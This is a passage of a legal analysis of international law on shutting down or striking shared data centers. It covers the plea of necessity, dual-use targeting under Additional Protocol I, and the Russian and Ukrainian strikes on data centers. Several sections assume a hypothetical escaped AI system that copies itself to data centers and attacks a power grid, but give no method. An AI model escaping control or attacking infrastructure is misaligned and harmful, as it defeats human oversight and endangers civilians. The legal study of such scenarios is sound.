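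The peril must also be imminent. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril can qualify if it is already certain and inevitable. A forecast that a rival's AI research will probably end in disaster within ten years would fail that test. The Commission's commentary allows for some disagreement among experts, but the evidence reasonably available must clearly establish the peril. Arimatsu and Schmitt think a state may also act early if it has reliable intelligence and will not get another chance. That could cover an AI system that will not attack for weeks but is about to copy itself to hundreds of data centers.

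### The only way, and the least harmful one

The words "only way" rule out the plea if the acting state has a lawful alternative. Arimatsu and Schmitt also infer from them that, if several unlawful measures are about equally likely to work, the state may use only the one that does the least harm to other states. It would therefore have to suspend the AI system's own servers, if it could, before cutting the power to everyone. The commentary also excludes anything beyond what is strictly necessary, so if engineers can delete the system during a six-hour outage, the plea does not excuse a longer one.

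The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records a disagreement among its experts about whether another government's lawful offer of help counts as an alternative. Most thought it does, so a state that ignored the offer and cut the power could not rely on necessity. A minority thought the state need only consider what it can do itself. The majority's view is better for the other tenants, because outsiders with influence over the provider often have the most selective tools.

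An acting state that lacks the skill for a precise but unlawful intrusion might instead want an ally to carry it out. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that the ally's position may depend on whether necessity makes the act lawful or merely excuses the acting state. If necessity is only an excuse, the ally may be liable for helping and may refuse, which could leave the acting state with a power cut as its only option.

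### A ceiling or a balance

The fourth condition does not mention the size of the peril. Read literally, it therefore sets the same limit on harm to others however great the peril, and a state that exceeds that limit cannot rely on necessity.

Article 24 supports this reading. It covers distress, the excuse for a pilot or ship's captain who breaks a rule to save lives, and the excuse is unavailable if the act is likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". The Commission could therefore have written a similar comparison into Article 25, but did not. The International Court of Justice has also said that the conditions are cumulative, so even an overwhelming peril cannot make up for failing the fourth.

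Arimatsu and Schmitt accept that the plea of necessity involves some weighing of interests, but hold explicitly that a state may not seriously impair another state's essential interest, even if it faces a far greater threat itself. In cases of doubt, they would treat the impairment as serious. France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic also rule out serious harm to another state's essential or vital interests, with no exception for an especially great peril.

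The commentary is less clear. It repeats the condition and then says that, "in other words", the protected interest "must outweigh all other considerations", not just in the acting state's view but "on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, whether these are individual or collective". That describes a balance, which is not equivalent to the condition, because an act can seriously harm one interest while saving another that is much more important.

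Both sentences could be true if the balance were an additional requirement, so that the acting state had to stay below the ceiling and also show that the interest it was protecting outweighed the harm. But anyone who wants to excuse a very harmful takedown will use the balance to replace the ceiling. Norway's position slightly supports this reading, because it borrows the commentary's description of necessity as setting aside an obligation "of lesser weight or urgency". But the importance of an obligation is not the same as the harm from breaking it. An obligation to respect a state's territory might seem less urgent than saving a city, and breaking it might still close that state's hospitals.

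On balance, the ceiling has better support. It follows from the text, whose conditions the International Court of Justice has accepted as customary law, and several governments have since repeated the ceiling.

### A takedown that saves lives and disables hospitals

Suppose an AI system in a shared data center is about to shut down the acting state's power grid in midwinter, which would probably kill 20,000 people. The host state has tried and failed to stop it. The only way to stop the system is to disconnect the data center for three days. Nearly all the host state's hospitals keep their records and prescriptions there, so disconnecting it would probably kill 30 patients.

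On the ceiling reading, the plea fails. Arimatsu and Schmitt count health care among every state's essential interests, and losing the records of almost every hospital for three days seriously impairs it. The plea would still fail if the blackout threatened to kill 200,000 people. On the balance reading, the plea probably succeeds, because 20,000 deaths outweigh 30. If the blackout would kill 50 people, the result would be uncertain, because the commentary gives no ratio.

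The ceiling protects patients in a country that did nothing wrong. It also limits the acting state, which will usually be the first to judge the plea and has every reason to overestimate its own danger. These reasons apply even when the ceiling forbids causing 30 deaths to prevent 20,000, though that result may seem absurd. The acting state could still go ahead with the takedown, but it would commit a wrongful act and owe full reparation, and the host state could respond with countermeasures. A defender of the balance can reply that a state should not count as a wrongdoer for doing what almost any government would do, and that states may stop taking seriously a rule they expect everyone to break.

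The result may also depend on the baseline for measuring harm. If the same AI system would disable the host state's hospitals next week anyway, the takedown might leave them no worse off. Article 25 does not say whether to compare the hospitals' condition after the takedown with their condition today or with what would have happened without the takedown. The second comparison makes more sense if the later harm is nearly certain, and under it the takedown might not count as a serious impairment. This comparison would not change the result in the original example, where only the acting state is in danger.

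An adviser would do better to look for ways to make the impairment less serious. An hour's warning might let hospitals print medication lists. The acting state might also reconnect the building for part of each day or help the hospitals restore copies of their data elsewhere. A warning could also alert the AI system, so the state cannot always give one.

### What the cases decided

The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 would satisfy the fourth condition on either of the two readings, so it does not help to choose between them. Britain bombed the stranded tanker only after other attempts to deal with the oil had failed, and Liberia, the flag state, lost a leaking wreck that it could hardly call an essential interest. Sloane doubts that the incident is much of a precedent. States soon negotiated a treaty on such accidents, which suggests to Sloane that they may have preferred clear rules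 to each coastal state's own judgment.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary pleaded ecological necessity for suspending and then abandoning its work on the dams in 1989. The International Court of Justice accepted that protecting the environment can be an essential interest. But it found that Hungary had not sufficiently established the perils, that they were not imminent, that Hungary had other ways to respond, and that it had helped to bring the situation about. The Court rejected the plea for these reasons, without deciding whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. The commentary still cites the judgment on the need to consider the other state's interests.

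Tribunals disagreed most sharply over Argentina's economic collapse. Three American energy companies claimed that Argentina's emergency measures had violated a 1991 investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity in each case. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) rejected the plea because Argentina had other options and its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. The tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) excused Argentina for the period from December 1, 2001 to April 26, 2003. It relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty, but found that Article 25 supported the same result. The tribunal in *Sempra* (2007) rejected the plea. Like the *CMS* tribunal, it found that Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis, and it was not convinced that the crisis had threatened the country's existence. A review committee annulled the *Sempra* award in 2010 because the tribunal had failed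 to apply the treaty's emergency clause.

The clearest judicial statement of the balance is in *LG&E*, where the tribunal said that the interest a state sacrifices must be less important than the one it saves. But the tribunal did not have to choose between a balance and a ceiling, because an energy company's losses were unlikely to seriously impair an essential interest of the United States. None of these decisions rejected the plea under the fourth condition, so the hospital example remains untested.

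The disagreement over Argentina's own role also matters in cyber emergencies. Lahmann suggests that emerging standards of "cyber hygiene" (routine precautions such as keeping software up to date) could affect whether a state's contribution to the danger counts as substantial. A government that had left its power grid unprotected for years might then be unable to plead necessity when an AI system broke in. Sloane finds this kind of result troubling because past mistakes could prevent a state from saving its people.

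### When private losses become a state's interest

Article 25 never mentions private people, so the losses of a data center's customers count only if they impair an essential interest of a state. No court seems to have said when that happens. Germany's approach, which considers how much the country depends on the service, is probably the best guide. Suppose an outage costs 5,000 businesses $2,000 each, a total of $10 million. That is 0.002% of a year's output in a $500 billion economy, where no essential interest would be at stake, but 5% on an island with a $200 million economy. The island's government would have a serious argument that the outage impaired an essential interest.

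The Argentine awards set different thresholds for an essential interest. *LG&E* accepted economic and financial interests as essential, while *Sempra* required a threat to the state's existence. A higher threshold makes necessity harder to plead, which protects uninvolved users. But if the same threshold applies to the interests a takedown may not impair, it also gives those users less protection once a state has a valid plea.

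It is harder to say whether deaths seriously impair an essential interest. If every state has an essential interest in protecting its citizens from serious physical harm, as Germany says, that interest is more plausibly in the state's general ability to keep its people safe, which a few deaths do not seriously impair. If the interest were instead in each citizen's safety, even one expected death might defeat the plea. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats a peril as grave if it would destroy an interest or leave it largely dysfunctional. If serious impairment means something similar, it would include losing the records of 190 out of 200 hospitals, but not of only 5. On that view, harm to patients in the five hospitals counts for very little under the fourth condition, although the acting state would still have to spare them if a less harmful method would work.

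The commentary's reference to "individual or collective" interests probably distinguishes the interests of particular states from those of the international community, rather than bringing private losses directly into the comparison. James Crawford, who guided the final text through the Commission, used "individual" in that sense in a 1999 report, which Sloane quotes, referring to "the individual interests of the State or States complaining of the breach".

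### Whose interests count

The host state almost always qualifies for protection, because the takedown interferes with computers on its territory. A third state qualifies only if the takedown also breaches an obligation to that state. The takedown probably does so if it stops the state from collecting taxes, which is a governmental function. The answer is less certain if the state's private hospitals lose records stored abroad, because the takedown has not interfered with computers on its territory or with a clearly governmental function. Arimatsu and Schmitt refer more broadly to the essential interests of "other States". An adviser should use their broader version, because a government whose hospitals have lost their records is unlikely to accept that it has no standing to complain.

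Article 25 also protects the essential interests of the international community as a whole, which the Commission's earlier draft did not mention. This might cover an outage that does a little harm in each of 100 countries, too little to seriously impair any one country's interests but perhaps enough to be serious in total. The *CMS* tribunal, however, found that Argentina's measures had not affected the international community's essential interests in any relevant way. Disabling a password service that much of the world relies on might seriously impair those interests, but switching off one ordinary data center probably would not.

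The fourth condition therefore does not protect many uninvolved users. If a game studio in a third state loses its players' data, or a shop there misses a week of sales, the state's essential interests are not impaired. These losses matter only as a reason to choose a less harmful method.

### Sloane's objections

Germany told its parliament in August 1914 that "necessity knows no law" as its troops invaded Belgium and Luxembourg. The commentary treats this as perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. Lahmann notes that the United Kingdom warned, while the Commission was drafting Article 25, that the provision would be open to very serious abuse.

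Sloane argues that the Commission largely created the modern rule and presented it as existing custom. In 1997 the International Court of Justice cited the Commission's draft but no state practice. In 2001 the Commission cited the Court, and in 2004 the Court relied on the Commission's final text. Most of the older incidents concerned threats to a state's security or survival, and nobody weighed one state's essential interests against another's in any of them. Sloane found no international tribunal that had upheld the plea before this century. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2012, because all eight national positions that CCDCOE collects are more recent. But eight states are a small share of the world's total, and some of the positions do little more than restate the article.

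Sloane's other main objection concerns the balance of interests, which Sloane sees as implicit in the structure of Article 25. Some national legal systems let a defendant plead that a crime was the lesser of two evils, because legislatures and courts have already settled roughly which harms are worse. International law has few such rankings, and often no court has jurisdiction. Sloane also thinks it unrealistic to expect a government facing disaster to hold back because another state would suffer. The ceiling at least spares the government from ranking 20,000 deaths against 30, but someone must still decide which interests are essential and which impairments are serious.

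Sloane would prefer an open weighing of the competing interests, guided by human dignity and welfare instead of the survival of states. That would help uninvolved users, because a patient would count as a person rather than as part of a national interest. But it would also remove the limit that protects the host state's hospitals in the example, and the result would depend heavily on who did the weighing.

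### Compensation when the plea succeeds

A successful plea of necessity excuses the acting state only during the emergency. Its obligations then revive, and it must let the data center reopen. Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for "material loss" despite its excuse. The commentary calls compensation a proper condition for relying on an excuse in some cases, but does not specify which. The *LG&E* tribunal thought that necessity freed Argentina from liability for the damage during the emergency. Sloane argues that a state that pleads necessity should normally pay for the harm once the emergency is over, and the older writers Grotius and Vattel also expected some form of repayment.

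A host state that did nothing wrong has a strong case for payment. It could claim the cost of restoring its hospitals' records, and perhaps its businesses' losses. But the commentary refers to losses suffered by states, so a business would depend on its government to make the claim and pass on the money.

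## Humanitarian law: whether the civilian parts of a targeted data center count

Under humanitarian law, an attacker weighs civilian harm only after establishing that its target is a military objective. If the data center is a civilian object, attacking it is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt. Schmitt stresses this order in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security), which he wrote after Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries in July 2026.

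Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

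A commercial data center is not inherently military, so its status normally depends on what the enemy's forces do with it now (its use) or will do with it later (its purpose). Schmitt explains that once they use it for military action, the extent of its civilian use does not affect its status. An army that rents 5% of the servers to plan operations can turn the building into a military objective, even if the other 95% serve shops and clinics. If the army moves out, the building becomes civilian again unless there is a reasonable basis for expecting the army to return.

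### Storage, AI training and AI operation

In their Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes, Klonowska and Schmitt have no doubt that a data center storing military intelligence makes an effective contribution to military action. A data center does not make such a contribution if it holds only the personnel files of civilian officials with no military role, such as park rangers.

Stored data is easy to copy, which makes the military advantage of destroying it harder to judge. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies still offers a definite advantage, though a small one. On that view the building is a lawful target, and the other tenants have to rely on the excessive-harm test for protection. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that the advantage might not be enough, in which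 case the building may not be a lawful target at all. The answer probably depends largely on how quickly the army using the data can switch to another copy. If switching takes seconds, the attacker seems to gain little, but a day's delay during a battle could matter a great deal.

A data center that is still updating an AI model for an army can qualify as a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt say that having trained the model before the army deployed it is not enough. If the model now runs elsewhere, bombing the chips that trained it does not interrupt the army's operations.

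A harder case is a company training a general-purpose model that an army might one day buy. Schmitt requires reliable evidence that the enemy will put the object to military use; it is not enough that the object could be converted. Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" more broadly. A contract providing for military use can be a sufficient sign of the enemy's intentions, and unusually powerful computers may qualify because an army could turn to them for battlefield simulations. On that reading, many of the largest AI data centers in a country at war would be potential targets before the army had used them. Alcala and Nasu accept, however, that such computers may not qualify if the army has alternatives, and they reject any presumption that data centers are targetable. Schmitt's reading still seems safer, because almost any large computer could help an army somehow.

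The easiest case is a data center running AI software that selects targets for an army, because shutting it down directly disrupts the army's operations. Klonowska and Schmitt add that armies want computing power close to the fighting to avoid delays, so any military use of the Amazon data centers in the Gulf was more likely to involve running AI than storing secrets. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), an article on the same strikes, also concludes that commercial data centers supporting military AI may be military objectives in some circumstances.

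### When the attacker is unsure

An attacker will often not know whether an army is among the tenants. Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, if there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is making an effective contribution to military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used". Evidence can rebut the presumption, as a Just Security article on an attack on Kyiv's Monastery of the Caves notes. Under the US Defense Department's manual, commanders are also to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

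The law does not demand certainty. Klonowska and Schmitt describe doubt as a continuum and say that the acceptable amount depends on factors including the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. An adviser should therefore want better evidence before approving a strike on a building that holds hospital records than on one used to mine cryptocurrency.

The attacker must also resolve its doubts before it attacks. Iranian state television said Iran had struck the Amazon data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Klonowska and Schmitt reply that a state cannot attack a building to find out what role it plays. If no armed force was using the buildings or almost certain to use them later, the strikes were unlawful however little damage they did.

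### An AI system that serves no army

The escaped AI system might instead attack the acting state's power grid from a commercial data center that no army uses. Schmitt defines military action as the fighting and war-supporting activity of the enemy's forces. Because no state or group's forces direct this system, the data center makes no contribution to military action and remains a civilian object. The acting state may not attack it, so the excessive-harm test is never applied, even if the system is about to cause thousands of deaths and a strike would kill nobody.

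The acting state could reply that stopping the system would bring a definite military advantage because its army needs the power grid. That might satisfy the second condition, but not the first. Calling the system's own attacks military action would not satisfy the first condition either, because no enemy force is behind them.

The result would change if the host state's army took over the system or moved its own work into the building. The ban also covers only "attacks", and a remote suspension that breaks nothing may not count as one. But humanitarian law restricts a missile strike more in this emergency than in an ordinary war, where an attacker may bomb a data center running the enemy's targeting software even if this kills some civilians.

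### One building or many parts

If an army uses part of a data center, the attacker has to know how much of the site has become a target. This is fairly simple when the structures are separate. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel, and only those tanks can be military objectives. The same reasoning would apply to a data center campus with three separate buildings.

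When the military uses only part of a building, most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective. Schmitt is in a minority who think the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and strike it alone. Alcala and Nasu also divide a data center into parts. They argue that it is "not a singular object" and that a lawyer must examine the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications.

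Even if the whole building is a lawful target, damage to its civilian parts might still count as incidental harm. The United States and Israel say it does not, at least when the attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. Under this whole-object view, a hospital's servers in the building are part of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the best-known supporter of the component view, under which the attacker must count damage to the civilian servers as incidental harm and spare them where feasible.

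Suppose the AI system on 2,000 of the invented data center's 40,000 servers belonged to the host state's army. A missile would wreck most or all of the other 38,000. That damage would not count under the whole-object view, but under the component view the attacker would have to weigh it against the military advantage. The attacker would also have to consider less destructive methods, such as a cyber operation that cuts off the army's access or a strike on only the area housing those 2,000 servers.

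Under both views, harm to staff inside the building counts, because they remain civilians, and so does damage to the neighbors' property. Lawyers disagree about whether the whole-object view also counts patients who die elsewhere because their hospital has lost its records. Klonowska and Schmitt say that such deaths count under both views if the attacker could foresee them. But Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier of the University of Geneva, in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025), describe the whole-object view as ignoring any harm that comes from ending the target's civilian use, which would exclude the patients as well as the servers. Klonowska and Schmitt's version fits the Protocol better, because the Protocol prohibits excessive "incidental loss of civilian life" without excluding people who depended on the target.

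### What courts and experts have decided

Two decisions are often cited in support of the whole-object view. In *Prlić*, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the destruction of the Old Bridge at Mostar, which both soldiers and civilians used. In its *Western Front* award, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered Ethiopia's bombing of an Eritrean power station. Kolb and Germanier report that each body found the entire structure to be a military objective despite its civilian use.

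That shows an attacker may aim at a dual-use object, which supporters of the component view accept, but it does not by itself show that the attacker may ignore the civilian use. *Prlić* comes closer to showing this, because the trial judges had found the destruction disproportionate because it cut off civilians, and the appeal judges reversed the conviction on this point. But the charge was wanton destruction, not launching a disproportionate attack. And a bridge has no separate civilian part, whereas a hospital may have its own rack of servers in a data center.

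Another weakness of the *Western Front* award is the commission's statement that there could be few clearer military advantages than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this blurs the line between military advantage and political pressure. If political pressure counted as a military advantage, a state could justify bombing almost any data center whose loss would make civilians tired of the war.

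The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes a middle position. According to Kolb and Germanier, its experts treat every dual-use object as a military objective but require the attacker to consider harm to the object's "clearly distinguishable civilian components". A rack that a hospital rents for itself would probably count as such a component. A clinic's virtual machine on the same processor as an army's would be much harder to distinguish, so the cheapest and most common kind of cloud service might get the least protection.

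More recently, judges at the International Criminal Court ordered the arrest of Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid. Newsday reports that the judges found the expected civilian harm would have been "clearly excessive" even if some installations were military objectives. Most of the civilian harm from hitting a power plant comes from the loss of electricity, so the finding is hard to reconcile with a rule that ignores a target's civilian function. However, the judges found only reasonable grounds to believe this and were not ruling after a trial.

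State practice gives less support to the component view. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in the *Yale Law Journal*, trace modern dual-use targeting to the American-led air campaign against Iraq in 1991, which hit bridges and electrical infrastructure. They argue that the United States has played a critical role in expanding such targeting and that its practice shapes the law.

### The argument for internal proportionality

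Kolb and Germanier give the fullest argument for applying the component view to computer systems. They borrow a distinction from an ICRC expert report. "External" proportionality covers harm to people and objects other than the target, such as a house that the blast destroys. "Internal" proportionality covers the loss of the target's own civilian part or function. If an army's data center also runs a hospital's records, both the loss of the records system and the deaths that follow are internal harm.

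They argue that external harm is rare in cyberspace. They find only two known cyberattacks that could have caused it, on a German steel mill in 2014 and an Iranian steel plant in 2022. Disruption is far more common. The CyberPeace Institute counted 510 disruptive attacks on Ukraine and 187 on Russia in connection with their war. A peacetime attack on blood-testing services at London hospitals in June 2024 led to one death and 14 cases of moderate harm. If attackers could ignore internal harm, the proportionality rule would hardly ever limit a cyberattack on a dual-use system.

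This is a strong argument about consequences, but it does not show that states have accepted the rule. The United States could answer that a rule may have little effect in some settings. The argument is also weaker for missiles, which regularly kill people and damage other buildings, so proportionality would still limit many missile attacks even if harm inside the target did not count.

The component view does not make an army immune when it hides among civilian servers, although supporters of the whole-object view can also argue that counting those servers rewards the army for hiding there. The component view forbids a strike only if the total harm is excessive, and it allows the attacker to cause more harm the more important the army's servers are. Commanders must already estimate damage to neighboring buildings, so they can at least try to estimate damage to the racks next to the target.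 The component view is clearly better for uninvolved users, and it also seems closer to the Protocol's aim of limiting civilian damage. But an adviser to a US commander could not assume that the US government would apply it.

### How Russia and Ukraine justified their strikes

Russia's defense ministry has mostly claimed that Ukraine's forces were using the data centers Russia hit. On September 17, 2026, it announced a strike on the largest data center supporting Ukrainian military servers, which it said handled intelligence, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes Ukraine's largest military data center* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026) reported a similar claim by the ministry about Datagroup's data center in Kyiv. In October the ministry named four more data centers that it said served the interests of Ukraine's armed forces, according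 to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026).

If these claims are true, the buildings made an effective contribution to military action, but the claims are too general for outsiders to check. Other Russian explanations fit the law less well. In Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026), the military analyst Alexei Leonkov listed stopping scams inside Russia among the aims, but preventing fraud is not a military advantage. Meduza reported that Russia also called the strikes a "mandatory digital detox", which sounds more like a taunt aimed at civilians than a military aim. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the strikes were meant to weaken Ukraine's economy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. A bad motive does not protect a real military objective, but it is a reason to ask whether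 Russia checked each building.

Ukraine said it struck the data centers in retaliation, according to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). It hit Yandex's data centers and a facility that the Russian bank Sberbank used. After the strike in Kaluga, the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point boasted that the 63-megawatt site was Yandex's largest data center. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) quotes no claim that Russia's army was using the site, although the other targets it lists from that day were linked to missiles.

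Ukraine cannot justify a strike on a civilian data center as retaliation, because it is a party to the Protocol, and Article 52(1) forbids reprisals against civilian objects. But a retaliatory motive would not make a strike on a military objective unlawful, because such a strike is not a reprisal, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* explains. Whether or not it is retaliating, Ukraine needs to show that each data center served Russian military action.

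An attacker would need evidence about the particular Yandex data center, not just about the company. *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan, argues that an attacker must assess each facility rather than the business that owns it. Ukraine had struck more than 20 Wildberries warehouses, and President Volodymyr Zelensky called the wider campaign "long-range sanctions". Khachatryan replies that the law of targeting, unlike sanctions, applies to objects rather than companies. Evidence from several sites can support an inference about another only if the inference is strong. If Russia's army ran software in Yandex's Vladimir data center, that alone would not make the one in Kaluga a target.

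Ukraine might instead argue that companies such as Yandex and Sberbank help pay for Russia's war. The United States accepts attacks on some "war-sustaining" economic targets, but Schmitt and most states consider the link between revenue and military action too weak. Under the American view, a data center could become a target because of the money it earns, even if it had no military customers.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines Russia's and Ukraine's justifications for their strikes. According to the pro-Russian outlet ANNA News, the two lawyers concluded that Ukraine's strikes may violate humanitarian law because Ukraine had not presented evidence of military use. ANNA News's headline and opening mention only the criticism of Ukraine, so they are weak evidence of what the lawyers think of Russia's strikes. Either government may also have unpublished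 intelligence.

### The defender's duty to separate workloads

A party to a conflict that uses a shared data center must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest three ways to do this.

An army can avoid commercial data centers. South Korea built a separate data center for its defense data, and North Korea's attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. An army that needs a commercial provider can keep its work in physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon builds for the US Defense Department. If it cannot separate the work, it can at least stay out of data centers that hold health or banking data.

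The duty requires only what is feasible, and Israel argues that commercial clouds give it storage and advanced chips that its own data centers cannot. That may excuse some sharing, but it hardly explains why an army would need to share data centers with hospitals in particular.

How well the other tenants are protected depends on how they are separated from the target. A separate building protects them on either view because it is a separate object. Separate racks in one building help mainly under the component view. Separate virtual machines on the same server may not help at all against a missile.

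The Digital Economic Security Lab reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, which put them out of reach of most Russian strikes. If an army moved its targeting software to a commercial data center in a neutral country, that could shift the danger to the other tenants there. The army's duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks might not cover those tenants, since it applies to civilians and objects under the army's own control.

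Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, the attacker must still obey the rules on civilian harm even if the defender fails to separate its workloads. By the time of an attack, it may be too late to move anyone. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face once a war begins.

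## Humanitarian law: lost services, lost data and excessive harm

When an army's use of a data center makes it a lawful target, the other tenants' protection depends on which losses the attacker must count as civilian harm. A technician's death and fire damage to a neighboring building clearly count, because Additional Protocol I covers civilian death, injury and damage to civilian objects. Under the component view, the destruction of a hospital's servers inside the data center also counts.

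Inconvenience does not count in the proportionality assessment, so an attacker may ignore the fact that commuters cannot order taxis, even if two million are affected. Schmitt writes in his Lieber Institute essay that fear falling short of terror does not count either. The Protocol's list of harms also does not mention lost income.

The most common losses in a data center outage are harder to classify because they can occur without physical damage. Servers may stop working, or files may disappear from servers that still work.

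### Systems that stop working without breaking

The rule against excessive harm covers only attacks, which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A missile strike qualifies, but if hackers switch off servers without causing physical damage, lawyers have to decide whether the outage is itself a violent result.

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compares governments' published positions and finds 24 states that mention the meaning of "attack". Six of them (Australia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) take what the report calls a restrictive view, which requires physical harm. Twelve, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan and Slovenia, take an expansive view,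 under which disabling a system can be enough. The ICRC shares the expansive view. The other six states leave the question open.

The numbers make these groups look more clear-cut than they are. Israel says plainly that only death, injury or physical damage counts, so a loss of functionality matters only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow, as when a power cut at a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. The United Kingdom refers to effects that are the "same or similar" to those of a conventional attack, a phrase that a government lawyer could stretch to cover a very long outage. New Zealand includes loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which Biggio and Kastelic take to mean a permanent loss.

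States that define "attack" broadly also differ on what qualifies. France counts an operation as an attack once the targeted system stops providing its service, even if the interruption is temporary and reversible. Japan gives the example of a loss of functionality at medical institutions. Costa Rica says that encrypting data with ransomware could qualify.

Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* took the middle position that a loss of functionality counts as damage if the repair requires new physical components. That test would cover malware that ruins a server's circuit boards, but not malware that a restart removes.

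Even if an attack has clearly taken place, the attacker still has to know whether a stopped civilian system counts as incidental damage. Schmitt (2019), in *Wired warfare 3.0*, accepts that "damage" can reasonably include loss of functionality, but says an attacker need not count the temporary loss of civilian services that depend on the target unless that loss risks physically harming people or damaging objects. Similarly, he says, an attacker who strikes a shop where fighters have hidden weapons need not weigh the customers' inability to shop there. He concedes that computer networks make such knock-on effects worse and that the problem deserves serious attention. Klonowska and Schmitt wrote in Just Security in 2026 that lawyers still had not settled whether non-physical indirect effects ever count.

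### Whether data is an object

The attacker must count damage to civilian "objects", so whether deleted files count depends on whether data is an object. Only 11 states have addressed this, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Denmark and Israel say data is not an object, though they accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical things. Seven states, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, say data is an object, and two are undecided. The ICRC calls the question unresolved but warns that failing to protect essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records, bank accounts and voter lists, would leave an important gap in the law.

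The argument that data is not an "object" under humanitarian law rests largely on a 1987 ICRC commentary, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". Most of the experts who wrote the first *Tallinn Manual*, in 2013, concluded that data is neither. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, most of those who wrote the 2017 edition agreed.

In *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák (2015) argues that the experts misread the commentary, which dates from two years before the invention of the World Wide Web. The commentary emphasizes that objects are tangible in order to distinguish the things an army can attack from the aims it pursues, such as victory. In this respect a database is more like a bridge than an aim, because an investigator can check whether it is intact, damaged or gone.

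Mačák also argues that the meaning of "object" can change. The International Court of Justice has presumed that states expect a general term in a long-lasting treaty to change in meaning, and the Protocol has no end date. Because the Protocol is meant to protect victims of war, he prefers the reading under which erasing a hospital's records counts as destroying a civilian object.

His argument from the French text is weaker. It relies on *biens*, a word for property that includes intangible things in some French-speaking legal systems. But the 1987 commentary, which *Wired warfare 3.0* quotes, defines *biens* as tangible too.

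Schmitt had objected that treating all data as an object would go too far, because deleting one harmless e-mail would become an unlawful attack. Mačák replies that the rules for paper letters would also work for e-mail. An army may not single out a civilian's letter for destruction, but it may attack a post office that enemy troops have occupied, even if letters burn, provided the total harm is not excessive.

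Schmitt (2015), in *The Notion of 'Objects' during Cyber Operations*, replied for the majority of the *Tallinn* experts that the law had not advanced that far. He had also doubted that states would accept a rule that limited so many of their operations. The letter comparison works well for files lost incidentally, but it doesn't fully resolve his concern. If data is an object, an army may not delete a propaganda video from a civilian server unless the video is a military objective, and some governments will want to keep that option. But all the governments named above as treating data as an object published their positions after this exchange, so states are more willing to accept the rule than Schmitt expected, although seven states are still too few to settle the matter.

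### Two scenarios

Biggio and Kastelic apply both disputes to an imagined pair of data centers on the same power grid. An army uses one to simulate weapons and battles, and the other runs civilian software and stores social security data. The enemy plans to put malware into the grid's control system. In the first scenario, the malware is expected to wreck the data centers' power equipment and start fires. In the second, it is expected to delete data and stop services without causing physical damage.

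| Expected effect | Restrictive reading | Expansive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fires and physical damage | An attack. The attacker counts casualties and damage to civilian buildings and hardware | An attack. The attacker also counts lost civilian data and software |
| Deleted data and lost services, with nothing broken | Not an attack. Only a general duty of constant care and some special protections apply | An attack. The attacker must distinguish military from civilian data, weigh the civilian loss and take precautions |

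In the first scenario, the two readings differ only over the data, and the difference is small if the social security agency has a copy elsewhere. In the second scenario, the difference is very large. The restrictive reading would allow the enemy to erase a country's only social security records without considering whether the harm was excessive. The expansive reading would prohibit the enemy from using malware that spreads uncontrollably through military and civilian data, because that would be an indiscriminate attack.

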